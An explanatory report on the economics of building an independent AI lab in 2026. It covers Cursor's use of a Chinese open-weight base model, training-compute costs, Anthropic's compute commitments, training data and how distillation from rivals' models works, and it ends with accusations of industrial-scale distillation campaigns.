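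In Ahn (안, 2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu calls equal competition with the American leaders unrealistic even with this effort, and aims to match China's top open models. South Korea is paying mainly for independence, which is a separate goal from reaching the frontier.

### Cursor's borrowed base model

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. For years it relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) argues that this reliance left Cursor little freedom to set its prices and made building its own model a strategic necessity.

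Cursor launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without saying that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. A developer worked this out within hours. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss".

According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on software tasks in an environment that closely copied its own editor. On Cursor's private benchmark, which draws on its engineers' real work, Composer 2 scored 61.3, up from 36.0 for Kimi. That put it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9).

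The gain looks smaller on a public test. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming tasks in several languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reported 73.0. Cursor clearly made a better model for its own product, but how much the model improved at programming in general is less certain.

Composer 2 would have failed the Korean rule at once. Yet Moonshot would have been fairly easy to replace. Before choosing Kimi, Cursor compared it with two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2:

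| Cursor's test | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about software libraries (higher is better) | 83.2% | 79.2% | 68.9% |
| Errors in reconstructing a file after many edits (lower is better) | 86 | 92 | 66 |
| Total prediction error on Cursor's private code (lower is better) | 13.81 million | 14.11 million | 11.75 million |

The last row shows the total error instead of the per-token average that log-perplexity measures, so differences between tokenizers don't distort it. DeepSeek's total was 15% lower than Kimi's, and DeepSeek won two of the three tests. But Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

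Switching would have taken perhaps two months. Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old when Composer 2 came out, according to the venture investor Tunguz, so unless Cursor had early access, it did all its additional training on Kimi in that time.

Cursor tends to describe its independence as a share of the computation. Lee Robinson, an employee, said about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from the base model. On its *Composer* page, Cursor says it did 85% of all the computation for the next version, Composer 2.5. If so, repeating Moonshot's 15% would have added only about 18% to Cursor's bill (15 divided by 85).

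The percentage is a poor measure of how much Cursor depended on the base, even though it makes the base look minor. It doesn't count the data and experience needed to pretrain a large model, or the runs that fail along the way. It also doesn't show whether Cursor could have used another base. Cursor could have depended heavily on a base that accounted for 5% of the computation if no other would do, and very little on one that accounted for 50% if others were available.

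### A copy that nobody can recall

A company that downloads an open-weight model could evidently keep improving its product for some time, even if it never received another base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same version of Kimi K2.5 it had used before, and its score on a harder edition of Cursor's benchmark still rose from 52.2% to 63.2%.

Cursor would eventually want a newer base model, and Moonshot might stop publishing them. That would matter little if other developers kept releasing models of similar quality. But all three base models Cursor considered came from Chinese companies, so a single decision by the Chinese or American government could cut off access to all of them.

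The disadvantage of falling back on American models has varied. In March 2026 Tunguz calculated that the leading American open-weight models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for the Chinese ones. By early December, Raschka measured a gap of 84 days between the two countries' best open-weight models. A company selling a coding tool might tolerate that, but one trying to reach the frontier would start from a base about six months behind it.

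Cursor also relied on a hosting company, Fireworks. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. During reinforcement learning, Fireworks ran the model as it attempted the practice tasks. If Fireworks had withdrawn, Cursor would have needed another host or its own machines.

### Renting computing power from a rival

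A lab that trained all of its model's weights itself would pass the Korean rule on weights, even if it rented all its computing power from a company with competing models. If that company ended the contract, however, the lab would have the weights but no way to run the model for customers or train it further.

How soon it recovered would depend on who had spare capacity and what chips they used. Cursor, for instance, wrote some of its training software exclusively for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It could move that software to another owner's Blackwell chips far more easily than to chips designed by Google.

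Cursor came close to this position. In April 2026 it said it was "bottlenecked by compute" and announced a deal with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to train models on Colossus. Colossus is the data-centre complex of Musk's xAI, which makes the competing Grok models. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration.

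In July, SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5, which Cursor called "the first we've built for more than software engineering", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). SpaceX bought Cursor in August and has since renamed the editor Grok Build. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) adds that OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models from the editor on 12 November but has extended access with no end date.

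Cursor gave SpaceX, a competitor, an option to buy the whole company because it needed computing power. There is no sign that SpaceX threatened to cut Cursor off, and its price was higher than the valuation of just over $50 billion that Cursor had been discussing with investors. Cursor also said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much computation in total. That would end its need for Moonshot's weights but make it rely far more on SpaceX's data centres.

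### A working definition

No lab is independent in the strictest sense of needing nobody else. Google comes closest among the leading labs because it designs its own chips and owns its data centres. But it relies on other companies, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to make the chips, and the most advanced chip factories need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

A standard that every lab fails can't help a new company decide what to build and what to buy. A rule based on where the weights came from separates some developers from others, but under it the lab that rents everything from a rival would count as independent, while a company that could swap its base model in two months would not.

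A more useful standard is that a developer is independent if it could still train its next competitive model after any single partner withdrew. A model is competitive if it is good enough for the market the developer has chosen, which for a frontier lab means a frontier model. A developer also fails this standard if losing a partner would delay the model until it was no longer competitive.

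## Computing power and money

In October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining a large base model called MAI-Base-2. At market rents, the final training run would have cost between $34 million and $72 million, which many start-ups could raise. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is closer to the cost of staying at the frontier, because the MAI-Base-2 figure covers only one training run of one base model.

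### The price of one training run

MAI-Base-2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its parameters are divided into many groups, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time, and only the active ones add to the arithmetic.

The usual estimate of that arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

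training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 counts the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The model performs about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 80 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, training took 6 × (8 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the model saw each token once. Using all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token would have taken 35 times as much.

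Renting the chips used for MAI-Base-2 would have cost about $34 million to $72 million, depending on the rental price. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. Tunguz found that the rental price of the B200, the GPU inside the GB200, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later.

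The chip-hours and the FLOP estimate are reasonably consistent. A GB200 GPU can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 14.6 million hours would allow 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft's run would then have used 18% of the theoretical maximum. Chips fall short of that maximum because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining in their estimates for Chinese labs.

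Microsoft has its own data centres and probably paid less than a company renting capacity would. A start-up might pay more, or fail to find the chips at all, since the hourly price of one GPU is a poor guide to whether anyone has 16,000 of them wired together and free for six weeks. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that helps AI labs find capacity, compares renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs".

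### What the sum leaves out

Microsoft trained other models before MAI-Base-2. Notes by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood describe MAI-1, trained on about 15,000 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs, and then MAI-Base-1, which used 8,192 GB200s. The $34 million to $72 million excludes the cost of these earlier runs, which Microsoft may have learned from, and the cost of post-training.

The largest omission is probably experiments. Before a final run, a lab tests ideas at various sizes, generates artificial training data and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with everything three labs spent on computing for research and development (R&D). The last column below is the product of the two before it.

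| Lab | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

These estimates are uncertain. MiniMax's share, for instance, depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. The shares also measure spending, not computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the split in computation may be less lopsided.

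If Microsoft's run was between 9.6% and 22.6% of its R&D computing, all of that computing would have cost between $150 million and $750 million. This estimate is rough, because Denain and Wu's figures for final runs include post-training and cover all the models a lab released in about a year.

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a new lab could avoid much of that spending by learning from others. Labs that do this should use a larger share of their R&D computing for final training runs than OpenAI does. In the table, MiniMax's share seems to be larger, but Z.ai's is barely so, and three labs are too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax used most of its R&D computing for something other than the models it released.

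A lab also needs computing power to serve its customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about equally between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. If final training runs still used about a tenth of R&D computing, then roughly 5% of OpenAI's computing went to final training, 45% to research and experiments, and 50% to serving users. The 5% is extrapolated from 2024, and a lab that now does far more reinforcement learning may have a different split.

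Anthropic seems to spend an even smaller share of its computing budget on customers. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of this went to serving customers and most went to R&D. At the higher of the two rental prices, MAI-Base-2's final run would have cost less than 1% of that $8.9 billion.

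A company also has to pay for staff and other expenses. Epoch's estimates, reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), put computing at 57% to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing. The remaining $2.9 billion, for salaries and other expenses, was at least forty times the cost of Microsoft's training run.

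### How much computing power the labs have

Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs that would provide the same computing power. Its estimates for the end of 2025 cover research, training and serving together:

| Lab | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
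| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

A GB200 GPU has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100. The 16,000 GB200s that Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2 were therefore equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, or a little over 2% of the computing power OpenAI had.

Computing power doesn't determine how the labs rank, though. Anthropic almost certainly had much less of it than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet its model led the Intelligence Index in November 2026. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and was not among the top three. A lab can evidently overcome a gap of less than two to one. A gap of ten to one is harder to overcome. Many Chinese and open-weight developers face a gap that large, and a new company would probably start even further behind.

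### DeepSeek and the cheap frontier model

In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's best models on some tests. Share prices fell sharply, and many people concluded that a tenfold gap in training compute hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model it resembled.

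Denain and Wu's formula turns the first number into a price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The estimate for Chinese labs assumes they use Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At that speed, training DeepSeek-R1 would take 1.1 million chip-hours. At 15% to 35% utilisation, it would take between 3.2 million and 7.5 million chip-hours and cost roughly $5 million to $22 million. The estimate is crude, partly because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, but training the model once clearly didn't cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

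The claim that DeepSeek's models were cheap had some basis, but people compared the price of a final training run with the whole budgets of American labs, which also cover experiments, abandoned models, staff and serving millions of users. Epoch considers many of the claims about DeepSeek's low costs overstated. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of R&D computing as those in the first table, a run costing $5 million to $22 million would imply a total of roughly $20 million to $230 million for R&D computing. That is several times the price of the run, though still little by American standards.

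The leading labs have increased their spending on computing. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and now spends that much in about four days.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth as much computation as a DeepSeek model, without saying which one. If he was comparing total computation, that model can't have been R1, which took only about a sixth as much as MAI-Base-2. He may have meant a later, larger model, or been comparing the computation needed to reach a given quality.

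### Cheaper models and a more expensive frontier

Two trends explain why people disagree about whether the industry is getting easier to enter. The computing power needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and cleaner data, but the leading labs keep using more. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% confidence interval of four to six). The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twenty times as much as MAI-Base-2.

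The falling trend is harder to measure. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, but that range doesn't cover training and partly reflects cheaper hardware. For training, the evidence is mostly individual cases. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, although its developers also used other models' outputs. Suleyman says MAI-Base-2 took a quarter of the computation of the OpenAI base model it beat in Microsoft's private tests.

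Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year while the frontier's grows by a factor of five. If today's frontier run takes 100 units:

| Years from now | Computation to match today's frontier | Computation in a new frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 500 |
| 2 | 11 | 2,500 |

After two years, an entrant could match today's best model for about a ninth of the price. By then, though, the leaders would be training with 25 times as much computation as they use today, and they would also have the more efficient methods. If everyone uses the same methods, the entrant's position relative to the leaders depends only on how much computing power each has. A company that wants a model good enough for translation or customer service can wait for the price to fall, but an entrant to the frontier has to keep up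 with the growth in the leaders' computation.

This simple model overestimates how far followers lag. Epoch found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the computing power would need about two years to reach today's frontier. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only about half a year behind on Barry's cybersecurity comparison, where open-weight models lag more than on most tests. Better methods alone could explain that only if they cut the computation needed a hundredfold each year, which nobody claims. Either followers must be benefiting a lot from the leaders' work, or the tests overstate their abilities.

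*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how a lab might make up for a tenfold shortfall in computing power. The lab could invent better methods than its rivals, but testing ideas at scale takes computing power, and some methods help more in larger runs. It could also copy what the leaders have found, which works to a degree. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computation. But the leaders also copy, particularly from rivals who publish their work, and they keep improving during a new run, which might take three months. Training on the leaders' outputs probably helps most, perhaps making the gap several times smaller. Overall, Epoch thinks a lab probably can't close the whole tenfold gap, though a big breakthrough in methods could change that.

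The gap is unlikely to close by itself, because the leaders' budgets are still growing. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At that rate, a new company that took a year to match Anthropic's current budget would then have about a quarter of what Anthropic was spending.

### Buying capacity years ahead

Data centres take years to build, so the labs order computing power long before they know what they will earn from it. In early November, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing showed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion.

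About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The second figure averages $106 billion a year, compared with a current rate of close to $40 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, a ratio of about two to one. To keep that ratio while spending $106 billion a year, it would need annual revenue of about $220 billion.

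Anthropic could get out of some of these commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total was subject to conditions or termination rights. The remaining amount, more than $680 billion, was not, and some contracts may require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a lab loses customers to its competitors if it orders too little computing power and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which means it expects demand to exceed the plan about nine times in ten.

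A standard model of inventory shows how cautious that is. Suppose a lab is considering one more unit of capacity. If demand turns out high enough to use it, the lab gains *G*, and if not, it loses *L*. When the probability that demand falls short is *q*, the lab should stop ordering at the point where

(1 − *q*) × *G* = *q* × *L*.

With *q* = 0.1, *L* is nine times *G*, so Anthropic is behaving as if an unused unit of capacity would hurt it about nine times as much as a missing one. This makes sense because too many unused units could bankrupt it. Google can cover the losses from a bad forecast with its advertising income, so it can order more aggressively. A start-up with no revenue has even less room for error than Anthropic.

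An entrant would not necessarily need $900 billion. The commitments run for almost twenty years, and much of the capacity will presumably serve paying customers. In the free-entry model, only the part that a lab must pay regardless of its sales belongs in the fixed cost *F*. But the entrant has to join the same queue for chips and electricity. If it orders capacity for its second model only after its first succeeds, that capacity may already have gone to someone else.

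Building data centres instead of renting computing power takes a great deal of capital. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, and OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch's case study of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing, but lenders have much better reasons to trust a company with billions in quarterly revenue than one that has yet to release a model.

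### Suppliers that are also rivals

OpenAI's need for computing power made it dependent on a partner early on. As Korinek and Vipra recount, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power, and by late 2024 Microsoft had provided close to $14 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic still own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also develop AI models.

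In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex" and lists the risks they carry (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). All three need computing power for their own AI products and could put those first when capacity is short. They could also learn from Anthropic's orders how its business is doing and use that to compete with it. All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models.

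Anthropic buys computing capacity from SpaceX, which trains the Grok models. SiliconANGLE reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029. By October the two companies had signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic is therefore helping to pay for a competitor's data centres, and SpaceX is giving up capacity it could have used for its own models.

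This mutual dependence partly protects Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a quarter in which Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Such a supplier would lose a lot by cutting Anthropic off. It would lose much less by serving its own researchers first during a shortage, so delay seems a more realistic danger than complete withdrawal.

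Anthropic has also made its suppliers easier to replace. Its software can distribute work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, though Anthropic says it took "years of significant investment to build". By the withdrawal test, the software should help Anthropic survive the loss of any one supplier if the others have spare capacity, but capacity is so scarce that they may not.

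Anthropic's next step is Anthropic Direct, a programme in which other companies will find the sites and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. This should reduce Anthropic's dependence on the big cloud companies but won't end it, because Google and Amazon are among its largest infrastructure partners this year, with $20 billion and $15 billion of potential financing. The largest partner is Broadcom, at $42 billion, which also supplies Google's TPUs.

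An entrant would have none of these defences at first. It would probably write its software for one kind of chip, rent from one or two companies, and be a minor customer of each. It would not have to take capacity from the frontier labs, because plenty of chips exist outside them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. But many of the largest clusters belong to companies that compete with their tenants.

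### Export controls and Chinese labs

Chinese labs are further limited because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions affect the quality of the chips as well as the number. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market under an early version of the rules. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links between chips, so it spends more time waiting for data. If that lowers utilisation from 35% to 25%, the same training run takes 40% more chip-hours.

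China's own chips have not closed the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* compares Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. At equal efficiency, a training run that took 30 days on all of Colossus 2 would take 14 months at Horinger. The gap between the two countries' total capacities may be larger or smaller, but a lab training a single very large model benefits from having its chips in one place.

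Despite the export controls, Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Lower revenue is another reason for the gap. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they would struggle to match American budgets from their own sales.

In April 2026, Epoch thought the gap in computing power was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It was much less sure about the longer run, when Chinese chip production may catch up.

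## Training data and copying from rivals' models

Chinese labs stay within months of the leaders with perhaps a tenth of the computing power, and Epoch AI thinks training on the leaders' outputs probably helps them most. A new company needs trillions of tokens of text, and some of the most useful text comes from the companies it wants to catch, which could stop selling it.

### What an entrant can collect, buy or make

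Ordinary web text is the easiest training data to get. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company gathered 30 trillion tokens of text and code for MAI-Base-1, the predecessor of MAI-Base-2. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages and kept 794 billion, then took another 24 billion pages from the Common Crawl archive. Anyone can download that archive, but doing so gives them no rights to the content.

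Good text on specialised subjects is much scarcer. The software company Arize puts Microsoft's stock of high-quality mathematics at roughly 300 billion tokens, which Microsoft trained the model on more than five times. Microsoft had so much general web text that it used less than half of it in training.

Repeating scarce text can hurt a model's performance. Microsoft trained two models of equal size on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science and mathematics and one with extra code. The science-heavy model was better at predicting scientific text early on, as smaller experiments had suggested, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through training. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources full of near-duplicates, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one.

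Finding out which pages to use took a lot of compute, even if the pages themselves were free. Each model had 23 billion active parameters, so by the usual formula, training the two took 2 × 6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 90% of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in MAI-Base-1's main pretraining run. Microsoft also trained several thousand small models to compare mixtures.

A settlement over books gives some idea of what text can cost when its owners demand payment. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 500,000 works, or about $3,000 a book. The case concerned pirated copies, so this is not a licence fee. But at that price, if a book has 100,000 tokens, a million tokens would cost $30,000 and 30 trillion would cost $900 billion. Nobody could train a frontier model if all text cost that much. Microsoft licenses some collections, but it keeps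 the full list of datasets and suppliers secret, partly for competitive reasons.

Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes, is far cheaper. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens of output from its top public model, so a trillion tokens would cost $40 million. An open-weight model might produce them for a tenth of that. Quality is harder to achieve, because a model can write endless text without adding any information it did not already contain.

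Tasks for reinforcement learning vary widely in cost. A mathematics problem needs only a reliable solution, but a realistic programming task needs a working copy of a project and tests that distinguish good repairs from bad ones. Microsoft's post-training data included more than 5 million science and mathematics questions but only about 160,000 coding questions. These tasks are valuable enough that some rivals use Claude to generate them by the tens of thousands, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

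Records of real use are the hardest training data to get honestly. A start-up has no users yet, and even a company with many users may lack the right to train on what they type. Microsoft says it kept private customer data out of pretraining unless users had opted in or an agreement covered it. Such records are also sold illicitly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers who save people's conversations with American models without their consent and sell them to other labs.

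### Does more use make a better model?

Real use could protect the leaders through a feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. How strong the loop is depends on two numbers. Suppose 1% more data makes a model *a*% better, and a model that is 1% better attracts *b*% more users, who supply *b*% more data. A lab that starts with 10% more data than a rival gains another 10% × *ab* on the first turn of the loop, 10% × (*ab*)² on the second, and so on. If *ab* is below 1, the total advantage settles at

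10% ÷ (1 − *ab*).

With *ab* = 0.5, the 10% lead grows to 20% and stops. The lead grows without limit only if *ab* is 1 or more. The lab must also be allowed to train on the data, and its rivals must have no good substitute for the data.

In programming, *b* may well be large, because Zhang and colleagues found that users there respond strongly to better models. The size of *a* is less certain. Some of the best evidence for a useful effect comes from Cursor, which in September 2025 described training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But autocomplete is a narrow task, and users judge each suggestion immediately. When someone asks a chatbot about a contract and then closes the window, the lab learns very little about whether the answer was right.

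The market's history is also evidence against a strong loop. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a long head start in users, yet xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. That should have been nearly impossible if *ab* had been above 1 for general-purpose models. Coding agents could turn out differently, because their records include which changes passed the tests and which ones the programmer kept.

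### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. The process has four steps:

1. The developer assembles prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as repairing software or analysing data.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws away bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
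4. It trains the student to predict the saved text token by token, as in pretraining.

The last step explains why a student tends to inherit its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and the teacher gives it 70% of the time. If the student says "yes" with probability *s*, its average error on the teacher's answers is

−0.7 × ln *s* − 0.3 × ln(1 − *s*).

This is lowest when 0.7/*s* = 0.3/(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the student to make errors as often as the teacher does.

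Filtering can loosen that limit. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the developer has a program that recognises a right answer, asking four times produces at least one with probability 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. A student trained only on the correct answers can become more reliable than its teacher at problems of this kind. But on a problem that the teacher solves 1% of the time, four attempts succeed only about 4% of the time. The method therefore produces the fewest correct answers on the problems where the teacher is weakest, which are the ones on which a frontier lab would most like to improve.

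The teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, which would let a student model train on its own attempts instead of imitating Claude's.

### What the student learns

Early imitation models copied a rival's style better than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but on targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap except on tasks that the data covered heavily. Sernau's leaked memo had relied on similar favourable ratings a few weeks earlier.

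Reasoning transfers better. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
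| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model nearly matched R1 on the easier mathematics but fell more than nine points short in science, which requires knowing many facts as well as reasoning. The smaller students did much worse when trained on the same examples, so a company copying a rival's model still needs a good base model.

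DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter base model to reason using large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. That model scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the distilled one. For a lab with limited computing power, copying was the better option. But it didn't produce a model better than R1, and DeepSeek concluded that going further would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

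Delay also puts the copier at a disadvantage. A rival can't query a model until its developer offers it to someone, and by then the developer may already have a better one in-house. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, about as quickly as anyone could. It still had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result while Anthropic worked on the next model.

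### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to the website dearhueman, which cites CNN. Anthropic followed later that month with counts of the exchanges (a prompt and its answer) that it attributed to each lab.

| Anthropic's accusation | Lab | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
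| February | DeepSeek | about 24,000 across the three labs | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | included above | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | included above | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 25,000 | nearly 29 million, April to June |
| September | Alibaba | more than 3,500 at the peak | over 151 million, May to July |

The June figures come from a letter to US senators, described in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). They overlap with September's, so adding the two would double-count some exchanges. The difference of 122 million exchanges would have taken about six weeks at the peak rate of almost 3 million a day. Either Alibaba sped up after the accusation or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

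In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing Kimi customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saving some of the exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic said it counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days.

The US government went further than the companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six firms and call distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

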